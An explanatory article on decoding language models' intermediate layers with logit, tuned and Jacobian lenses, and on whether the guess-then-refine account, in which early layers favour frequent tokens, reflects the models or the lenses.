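# Guess-then-refine: how language models propose frequent tokens in early layers and revise them later

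## How can a prediction be read out of the middle of a language model?

Guess-then-refine is an account of how large language models use their layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* after decoding the intermediate layers of four open-weight models. In the early layers, the top-ranked token was mostly a very common one, such as a determiner or a preposition. By the last layer, the models had replaced most of these with tokens that suited the text. A language model's official output comes only after the last layer, so any statement about what it predicts halfway through depends on a tool for decoding the intermediate state. These tools disagree most in the early layers, which are the ones the main claim is about.

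### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It first turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. That vector passes through 48 layers, and each layer returns another vector of the same length. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

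Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the hidden state at *bank* can come to reflect a *river* three words back. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, and it often supplies factual knowledge. Both blocks add their result to the vector that they receive. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys research on the internals of AI models, layer $\ell$ computes

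$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving aside some rescaling inside the layer. The state after any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, or logits, one per token. A function called the softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

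$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities are for the next token. At the last position of "The capital of France is", a good model gives *Paris* a high probability. Sorting the scores from high to low gives every token a rank, and the token with rank 1 is the top-1 prediction.

### The logit lens

Every hidden state has the same length as the last one, so nothing stops a researcher from sending it through the final normalisation and the unembedding early. A lens is any method that decodes an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary in some such way. The simplest is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger, introduced in *interpreting GPT*:

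$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens involves no training. The final state equals the intermediate state $h_\ell$ plus the updates that all later layers add, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those updates to zero.

A toy model with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. It has four tokens, three layers, hidden states of two numbers, and no normalisation. The rows of its unembedding are (2, 0) for *the*, (1.5, 0) for *a*, (0, 2) for *Paris* and (0.5, 1) for *Rome*. The model scores a token by multiplying its row with the hidden state, number by number, and adding the results. The input is "The capital of France is". After layer 1, the hidden state is (1, 0.2). Layer 2 adds (0, 0.7) to it, and layer 3 adds (−0.5, 1.1).

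| After layer | Hidden state | *the* | *a* | *Paris* | *Rome* | Top-1 prediction | Rank of *Paris* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | *the* | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 0.9) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | *the* | 2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.25 | *Paris* | 1 |

The softmax gives *Paris* a probability of 10% after layer 1, 28% after layer 2 and 79% after layer 3. The top prediction is the same after layers 1 and 2, even though *Paris* rises from last place to second. Studies of depth therefore often track the rank of the eventual answer as well as the top prediction at each layer.

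A rank still describes only one token. To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over all tokens $v$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable $v$ is under $P$ than under $Q$, with each token weighted by its probability under $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If $P$ is the toy model's final distribution and $Q$ is the logit lens's distribution, the divergence is about 2.2 bits after layer 1, 0.9 after layer 2 and zero after layer 3. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

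Using GPT-2, nostalgebraist decoded layer-by-layer predictions for part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. After "an aut", the intermediate guess was *oreceptor*, which later changed to the correct *oregressive*. After "model with 175", an early guess of *million* changed to a comma, and the model never reached the correct *billion*. By the middle layers, the model's final top choice was usually already ranked near the top, and the KL divergence from the final output shrank fairly smoothly with depth. These results led nostalgebraist to suggest that the layers successively refine a guess.

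Some results did not fit the guess-then-refine account. In a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second *plasma*, but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. And if early layers simply predicted what usually follows a given token, their top predictions should look like guesses made without context. nostalgebraist found that they often did, but that just as often they were odd words like *Garland*.

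### Where the logit lens fails

The method works only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a concept at layer $\ell$ must already lie along the direction that it will have at the output. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vector at every layer. The rotations would lose no information, but the logit lens would return gibberish. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 keeps its coordinates mostly fixed, though neither guarantees it. Layers add to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

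A small change to the toy model shows how misleading the result can be. If layer 1 stored its two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.2, 1), and layer 2 swapped them back before adding its own contribution, the final output would not change. But after layer 1 the logit lens would now give *Paris* a score of 2.0 and *the* a score of 0.4, and a researcher would conclude that the model had the answer from the start.

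The logit lens did badly on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, so in 2021 nostalgebraist tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer in the calculation. Even with that change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21. The top-1 prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, whereas GPT-2's early layers almost never looked like the input. The same formula can therefore recover the input from one model and the upcoming output from another.

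Part of the cause is what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They measured how the numbers in the hidden states vary together (their covariance) at each layer of Pythia 12B, another EleutherAI model. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances were, and in many models the final layer differed sharply from the ones before it. A few dimensions with extreme values, which appear at some layers and not at others, made the problem worse.

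The logit lens failure that matters most for guess-then-refine is its systematic bias towards some tokens over others, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's own final probabilities. In most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final output of the 160-million-parameter Pythia differs from that of Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times as large, by only 0.0068 bits. Anyone using the lens to show that early layers favour certain tokens would have to rule out that the preference came from the lens itself.

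### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is to learn a correction for each layer. They freeze the model, so that none of its weights change, and give each layer $\ell$ a translator with two parts. The first is a vector $b_\ell$. The logit lens replaces all the later updates with zero, but those updates may be far from zero on average, and the final layer may count on that average being there. The vector $b_\ell$ supplies a learned constant in its place. The second part is a square matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. In the scrambled toy model, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would undo the damage. Together the two parts form an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector), and the tuned lens applies it before the usual decoding:

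$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Every translator starts as the identity, $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, which makes the tuned lens begin life as a logit lens. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{lens},\ell}\big)\right],$$

the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong. The true next token plays no part, and this gives the lens no incentive to learn things about language that the model does not know. The same $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ have to serve for every text, too, so the lens cannot memorise an answer for each prompt.

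Training takes little compute for models of moderate size. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. But the compute needed grows with the square of the hidden state's length, and for years nobody trained such lenses on models above 20 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restricted the matrices to a form that needs less compute and fitted 482 lenses to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In their tests on the smallest GPT-2, readings from the early layers were the furthest from the final output, even with full-size matrices. Training improves these early readings, but much of the final output still can't be recovered from them with an affine map.

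One test of the tuned lens was perplexity, which measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families that Belrose and colleagues tried, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and far less bias towards particular tokens. A translator trained for one layer also worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, and it lost more accuracy the more the layers' covariances differed, which supports the diagnosis of drift.

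A trained lens with low perplexity might still rely on information in the hidden state that the model's later layers ignore. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changed the lens's output most. Erasing a direction means setting the state's value along it to its average over the dataset. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found. They also erased the same directions inside the running model and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens's output but left the model's unchanged.

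A follow-up on the 160-million-parameter Pythia compared the kind of change as well as its size. At each layer, Belrose and colleagues took the ten directions that mattered most to the lens, replaced the state's values along them with values from a different, randomly chosen text, and checked whether the lens's distribution and the model's shifted the same way. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and better at later layers than at earlier ones. The evidence that lens and model move together is therefore weakest in the early layers, where the guess-then-refine account most depends on it.

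### The Jacobian lens, and three different questions

A newer method drops the goal of matching the final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, measure what a small nudge to a hidden state does further on. For a nudge at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the Jacobian is the matrix of resulting changes in the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$, to first order (as if the effect were exactly proportional to the nudge). Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer, which then takes the place of all the remaining layers:

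$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

When $J_\ell = I$, this is the logit lens again, followed by a softmax. The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens differ on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, the model has to work out *Mars* before it can answer *red*. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as depth increased, whereas the tuned lens showed *red* from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's output at every depth and the Jacobian lens the worst. Yet on these multi-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word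 disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's direction for it. The Jacobian lens also failed in roughly the first third of the model, where its output was mostly noise.

These results do not contradict each other, because the lenses suit different questions. The logit lens shows which tokens a raw hidden state favours, assuming the state uses the last layer's coordinates. The Jacobian lens lists the words that the state disposes the model to produce, now or later, in an average context. The tuned lens estimates the final output from the state as well as an affine map can, so showing *red* early is a success for it, even if the model has not yet done the computation that leads to *red*.

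Gupta and colleagues chose the tuned lens because the logit lens is unreliable at intermediate layers, and they used translators that Belrose's group had already trained. With this lens, a top-1 prediction of *the* after layer 1 means that an affine map, trained to anticipate the model's final output, ranks *the* first when applied to the hidden state at that layer. We can't tell from the formula alone how much of that ranking comes from the hidden state and how much from the map.

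## What do early layers predict, and is the guess the model's or the lens's?

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on text from English Wikipedia. They cut paragraphs at random word boundaries and gave the models only the part before each cut. Some of these prefixes were two words long ("Volume production"), and others were several sentences. They then used the tuned lens to get a top-1 prediction at each layer.

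To sort the predictions, they counted how often each token in a model's vocabulary occurs in Wikipedia and divided the vocabulary into four frequency buckets.

| Frequency bucket | Number of tokens | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Top1–10 | 10 | 23–25% |
| Top11–100 | 90 | 16–20% |
| Top101–1000 | 900 | 16–21% |
| Top1000+ | tens of thousands | 35–40% |

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-1 predictions were among the ten most common tokens, but by the last layer about 33% were. In Llama3-8B the share fell from about 57% to about 30%, and the other two models showed a similar trend. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of early predictions, and their share grew by around 300% by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern frequency-conditioned onset.

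They also measured the decision flip rate, which is the share of a layer's top-1 predictions that differ from the model's final prediction. At layer 1, the rate was about 80% for Top1–10 tokens in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, and almost 100% for Top1000+ tokens. The rates fell in later layers.

A flip can replace one very common token with another, such as *the* with *a*, but the Pythia figures limit how often this can have happened. If the earliest prediction is a top-ten token for 75 of every 100 prefixes, about 60 of those predictions change by the last layer. Only 33 of the 100 prefixes end with a top-ten prediction, so at least 42 of the 60 changes must be to tokens outside the top ten, and at most 18 can be swaps within it.

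Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing context. After one or two layers, attention has gathered little from the earlier words, and the model can't yet use most of its factual knowledge, which earlier research places in the middle MLP blocks. Someone guessing the next token without seeing the text would do best to name a very common one, and Gupta and colleagues think the early layers do much the same.

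### How much context do the early guesses use?

The flip rate gives a rough check on this explanation. Suppose that the layer-1 prediction did not depend on the prefix at all. It could then match the final prediction only by luck. If $r(v)$ is the share of prefixes for which token $v$ is the early guess, and $q(v)$ the share for which it is the final prediction, the expected match rate is

$$\sum_v r(v)\,q(v) \;\le\; \max_v q(v).$$

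A guess made without context can therefore survive no more often than the single commonest final prediction occurs.

In Pythia-6.9B, the most common final prediction is *the*, which makes up 4–5% of the corpus, or roughly a fifth of what the ten most common tokens cover together. If it also makes up a fifth of the 33% of final predictions that fall in the top-ten bucket, it is the final prediction about 7% of the time. The observed survival rate is about 20%, nearly three times as high, so the states after layer 1 probably already carry some context.

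This estimate assumes that the ten tokens are the final top prediction roughly in proportion to their frequency. *The* could well exceed its share, because it may often rank narrowly above the other nine. But it would have to make up about 60% of the bucket's final predictions for a context-free guess to remain the top prediction 20% of the time.

The early guesses may use very little context. A hidden state after layer 1 still contains a lot of information about the current token, and after *of*, *the* is a sensible guess whatever the sentence is about. A prediction based only on the last word would still look like a statistical guess, and it would match the final prediction more often than one based on overall word frequency. The flip rates don't show whether early layers use only the last word or more of the context.

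### Why a trained lens would favour common tokens

The calculation so far assumes the tuned lens's readings are accurate. The logit lens gives very different readings of the same hidden states, with Top1000+ tokens dominating the early layers and very common tokens in the minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early states. That explanation is reasonable, because near-random readings would also fall mostly in Top1000+, which contains 98% of the tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

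The two lenses differ only in the trained affine map, so the map accounts for the whole change from rare tokens to common ones. The map may reveal a preference for common tokens that the hidden state already encodes in different coordinates, or it may add that preference itself.

The way researchers train the tuned lens gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Let $P_x$ be the model's final distribution in context $x$, and let $\bar P$ be the average of these distributions over all contexts, known as the marginal distribution. Now take an extreme case, in which the hidden state carries no information and the lens has to output one fixed distribution $Q$ every time. Its average training loss splits into two parts:

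$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,\bar P)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first part does not depend on $Q$, and the second is zero only when $Q = \bar P$. The best output for a lens with no information is therefore the marginal distribution $\bar P$, in which common tokens rank highest.

Looking only at the top-1 prediction exaggerates the effect. If *the* has a probability of 5% in every context and every other token has less, *the* is the top-1 prediction 100% of the time.

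An invented example shows how closely this can imitate guess-then-refine. Suppose there are five equally common contexts. In each, the model's final distribution gives 20% to *the*, 50% to a noun that fits only that context, and the rest thinly to many other tokens. Averaged over the five contexts, *the* has 20% and each noun has 10%. A lens with no information about the context would output these averages and rank *the* first in all five, while the model ends with a noun in all five. A researcher would see common tokens in every early reading, none at the end, and a flip rate of 100%, even though the early states contained no guess.

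The same arithmetic applies to the missing-context explanation. Gupta and colleagues write that falling back on corpus statistics "naturally emerges out of the optimization pressures of the pre-training process". But ordinary pre-training scores only the model's final output, so it doesn't directly reward a good prediction after layer 1, whereas the tuned lens's training does. The argument that corpus statistics are the best guess when context is missing therefore applies to the lens at least as well as to the model.

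### The checks on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues recognized that the preference for common tokens might come from the lens, and they offer several replies. In one, they took each token in Pythia-6.9B's vocabulary and averaged the probability that the tuned lens gave it over all prefixes, at four intermediate layers. These averages matched the final layer's, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. This rules out a lens that simply inflates common tokens, but the tuned lens could still be falling back on the marginal distribution, which is the final layer's average. The lens with no information in the invented example would therefore pass this check perfectly.

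Another reply is that a bias from the training loss should appear at every depth, because the loss was the same for every layer. Gupta and colleagues found that very common tokens dominate only in the early layers, so the loss can't be producing a fixed preference for them regardless of what the states contain. But a fallback on the marginal distribution would produce the same pattern, because it would be strongest where the hidden state reveals least about the final output and would fade as the state became more informative.

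In their most direct test, they trained new lenses. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so a lens might learn a good translation for common tokens and neglect the others. For Pythia-6.9B, they cut the weight of *the* in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, making it comparable to that of tokens in the Top101–1000 bucket. *The* remained the second most frequent top-1 prediction in the early layers, while tokens actually in that bucket appeared much less often. This is good evidence against the idea that *the* ranks high only because training updates the lens for it so often.

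What the test implies about the marginal distribution depends on how the change worked, and the description fits two procedures. One would reduce the term for *the* in the loss at every position. With weights $w_v$, the best fixed output is no longer $\bar P$ but

$$Q(v) \propto w_v\,\bar P(v),$$

and a token with an average probability of 5% would drop to about 0.005%. A fully trained lens of this kind should almost never rank *the* first, even if the hidden states favoured it. The persistence of *the* would then suggest that training stopped well short of the optimum, or that the affine map could not lower *the* without also lowering similar common tokens.

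The other procedure would mostly skip the positions where *the* is the token being predicted. At the remaining positions, the model's final distribution still gives *the* some probability as a runner-up, and the lens would still be trained on that probability. In the invented example, *the* is never the final choice, so skipping those positions would remove nothing and the lens would still rank *the* first. On this reading, the result is compatible with a fallback on the marginal distribution. The test also changed the weight of only one of the ten tokens in the bucket.

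In the same experiment, the top early token varies, which could not happen if the lens output exactly the same distribution for every prefix. *The* is the most common final prediction but only the second most common early one. Together with the survival rate of about 20%, this variation suggests that the early readings depend on the hidden state, though most of their preference for common tokens may still come from the map.

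### Skipping ahead

Falling back on the marginal distribution is the extreme case of a more general behaviour. The lowest possible training loss is reached by outputting, for each hidden state $h$, the average final distribution over all the contexts that produce it, $\mathbb{E}[P_x \mid h]$. If $h$ carries no information about the final distribution, this average is the marginal distribution. If $h$ indicates what kind of answer is coming, it is an average over answers of that kind, even if the model has not yet computed which one is right. A tuned lens can only approximate this average because it is limited to an affine map, but training moves it towards the average.

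*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes the tuned lens as tending to "skip ahead" to the output. In one example, it showed *red* apparently before the model had identified *Mars*. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence, while the Jacobian lens showed a series of intermediate concepts. On a line of poetry, the tuned lens showed whitespace. The intermediate words sometimes appeared lower in its ranking, below predictions of the output.

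In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. When they removed the constant vector $b_\ell$, the tuned lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. So the tuned lens's whole advantage in predicting the final output came from a vector that is the same for every text. They conclude that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" in these layers. That is slightly too strong, because only the correction is independent of the input, and the hidden state can still affect the reading.

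If the lenses for Pythia and Llama work in the same way, frequency-conditioned onset has a serious problem. The logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, so the common tokens in the tuned lens's readings would have to come from $b_\ell$, which stands in for what the later layers add on average. The model would still have a general preference for common tokens, but the later layers would supply it, and the tuned lens would make it appear at layer 1. The guess-then-refine account would then have the order of events wrong, even though every reading was a good forecast of the output.

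Sonnet 4.5 is a different model with a separately trained lens, so the result may not carry over. Removing $b_\ell$ from the published Pythia lens would be an easy comparison, but Gupta and colleagues do not describe trying it. They did use activation patching, which changes the model's hidden states directly, on tasks with a fixed set of answers, but not to test the frequency-bucket result.

### Do other lenses give the same guesses?

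If the early prediction belongs to the model, lenses trained differently should agree on it reasonably well. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reading depends on the text used to fit the lens by fitting separate Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese web text and applying both to the same hidden states. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked *London* first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese word for London first.

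On another model, Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64–100% of the 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed for only 1–10%. He and colleagues also fitted lenses by ridge regression, a method closer to the tuned lens. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese versions of these lenses differed for 24–94% of prompts.

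In many of these disagreements, the lenses ranked different words first for the same concept. He and colleagues broke each token's score down into components that several tokens share, such as one common to *London* and its Chinese translation. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the two Jacobian lenses had different top tokens for 51% of prompts, but the same component contributed most to the top token's score for 75%. This agreement is more useful for judging whether a state is about London than for testing claims about token frequency. Those claims depend on which tokens a lens ranks first, and these could change with the language of the fitting text. He and colleagues tested only layers between 21 and 31, so their results do not directly measure the effect on early guesses.

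Pettyjohn and colleagues compared two lenses on the smallest GPT-2, one with a full matrix and one with a restricted matrix that had about a sixth as many weights. The two lenses agreed on the top token at only 56.7% of positions after the first layer, compared with 88.8% after the last layer and 70.3% on average over all 12. The restriction was not the only cause, because a version with as many weights as the full matrix still agreed with it only 79.3% of the time on average.

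Changing the training loss affected the early rankings even more. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained some restricted lenses using only the 512 tokens that the model itself ranked highest at each position. In the first four layers, these lenses' ranking of the leading tokens correlated slightly negatively with the full lens's ranking (−0.08, where 1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.34 for restricted lenses trained on the whole vocabulary.

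Such low agreement makes it risky to treat any single early token as the model's guess. Several tokens may have similar probabilities in the early layers, so that small differences between lenses decide which one ranks first. This explains the low agreement better than the idea that each lens returns a fixed distribution with a clear favourite, since two such lenses would agree almost everywhere. If the similarly ranked tokens are all very common, the disagreements would leave the frequency buckets largely unchanged. The published agreement rates cover only individual tokens, so we cannot tell from them how many disagreements cross from one bucket to another.

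## Do harder predictions take more layers?

Gupta and colleagues argue that easy predictions settle in early layers, while hard ones use most of the model. They call this complexity-aware depth use and base the claim on case studies of parts of speech, recalled facts, and tasks with a fixed list of answers.

The experiments on parts of speech and facts used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final top-1 prediction reached rank 1. A token can fall from rank 1 in a later layer, but this measure records only the first time it gets there.

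### Function words and content words

Every model received 100,000 prefixes for each part of speech, and the language-processing library spaCy labelled the predicted words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, predicted determiners such as *the* first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached rank 1 early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

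The early categories consist mostly of very common tokens, so the result may have little to do with difficulty. Suppose the lens returned *the* at every early layer, whatever the text. Each time the model's final prediction happened to be *the*, the first crossing would be at layer 1, although the model had computed nothing. If *the* made up 60% of the predicted determiners and the other 40% reached rank 1 at layer 11, the average would be

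$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 11 = 5.$$

Determiners would then seem to take about five layers, even though none of them did. Nouns would not seem to arrive early in the same way, because a lens that falls back on the marginal distribution never ranks a particular noun first. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that frequency could explain the result, which is why they turned to facts.

They also tried a stricter measure, the last crossing, which is the layer from which the token stays at its rank until the end. This removes chance hits. If the lens's top-ranked token in early layers shifted among *the*, *of* and *and*, each would often get an early first crossing by chance, but not an early last crossing. But if *the* ranks first from layer 1 onward, its last crossing is also at layer 1, so the stricter measure can't distinguish an easy prediction from a fixed preference for *the*.

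The logit lens is a better check because it is not trained, so it has no learned constant that could supply *and*. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and identified the first layer at which each generated token's distribution was close to the final one. In an answer to a graduate-level science question, words like *and* and *is* often settled at fairly shallow layers, while the answer itself and the tokens after signs such as + and = settled deep in the model. At least some of the part-of-speech pattern therefore does not depend on the tuned lens.

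The same example also controls for frequency. The token *13* settled in a late layer when it first appeared, and in gradually earlier layers as the model repeated it. Its frequency in the training text was the same each time, so the difference must come from the context, which already contained the number when the model repeated it. But this is one answer, picked as an illustration.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of tokens in each answer that settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Answers with a larger share were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.687 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark. They computed each correlation from the averages of five groups of answers, which usually gives higher values than individual answers would. The positive correlation is hard to explain by a simple link between difficulty and depth. Models fail more often on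 hard questions, so if difficulty alone caused late settling, we would expect more of it in wrong answers.

### Recalling a fact

The fact prompts came from MQuAKE, a dataset with items such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose answer is *New York City*. Gupta and colleagues grouped the facts by answer length (one, two or three tokens) and kept only cases where the model predicted the token correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

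This partly answers the frequency objection. No guess based on overall word frequency would put *City* first, so a correct reading at layer 12 has to draw on the hidden state, though it may not draw on much of it. After "New York", the last word or two are enough to suggest *City*, whereas the first token requires the model to know where the statue is. The fall from layer 27 to layer 12 therefore compares finding a fact with finishing a name. Those tasks differ in difficulty, but the comparison doesn't tell us whether one fact takes more layers than another.

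The three averages also come from different sets of prompts, with 409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. So Pythia-6.9B often got the third token right on facts whose first token it had missed, presumably because its input already contained the correct beginning. The difference in prompts probably did not create the gap, since the first-token set contains only facts the model could recall unaided, which should make those predictions look easier.

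Single-token answers reached rank 1 around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can predict the first token. Frequency is a simpler explanation. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own token, so single-token answers are probably better-known names.

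Multi-token facts needed more layers than single-token ones only when the model answered correctly, which fits the idea that the extra layers are used for successful recall. But a wrong prediction may not be the start of a long name, so the comparison among wrong answers may not be between short and long answers.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The remaining case study covers four tasks: answering exam questions with options A to D (MMLU), labelling film reviews *positive* or *negative* (SST), judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), and judging whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). Each prompt contained four solved examples. The tuned lens showed the valid options rising into the top ranks in the first half of the layers, while their order kept changing in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's predictions leaned towards A in the middle layers and towards C and D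 later. On film reviews, they leaned towards *positive* until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the options and then reasons about them. The evidence for the first step is stronger, because they plotted each option's rank averaged over all questions, which can hide when the model chooses. If A, B, C and D always filled the top four ranks and each was the answer equally often, every option would have an average rank of 2.5, even if the model had already chosen an answer to every question.

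They tested the collecting step with activation patching:

1. Run the model on a film review and save the hidden state at the last position after a chosen layer.
2. Run it on an MMLU question, and replace the state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and read the model's actual output.
4. Repeat for other layers.

After an early patch, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. The patched-in state had not yet fixed the answer format, and later attention blocks could still get the format from the MMLU prompt. After a late patch, the model answered *positive* or *negative*, so by then the state already carried the other task's format. These outputs don't depend on a lens, which makes them the best evidence in the paper that something specific happens at a particular depth.

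In three of the four models, the output switched roughly where the tuned lens had placed the transition. Llama3-8B was the exception, because tokens outside the expected lists, such as *neutral* and lowercase versions of the options, complicated the comparison. The test covers only the answer format, so finding out when the model chooses between A and C would require patching between two MMLU questions with different answers.

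### Varying the difficulty itself

None of these case studies compares easy and hard versions of the same task. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, came closer by testing Qwen2.5 models on everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics. They decoded each layer with the logit lens and found the layer where the KL divergence from the final output fell below half its maximum. In the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, this was layer 25 of 28 on all three tasks. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not cross this threshold at a deeper layer, and Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better results to the longer text rather than to more computation per token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found no sign that harder examples change how much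 layers depend on earlier ones.

Hu and colleagues admit that the measure is unreliable. For one small reasoning model, it gave layer 20 on sentence completion, layer 1 on grade-school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems. It also averages over all the tokens in an answer, and even a solution to a very hard problem consists mostly of ordinary words and routine steps.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by making every answer a single token. Their prompts were short family stories that stopped just before the answer. In one, Michael has a son whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model must predict the word for her relation to Michael (*daughter*). The number of relations to combine, or hops, ranged from 2 to 10, with 100 test stories for each. All the answers came from the same 14 family words, so word frequency is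 a much weaker explanation for any difference between hop counts. They used the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close a state already was to a readable answer, rather than what later layers would turn it into.

In all the pretrained models, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy then began to rise at the same layer however long the story was. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

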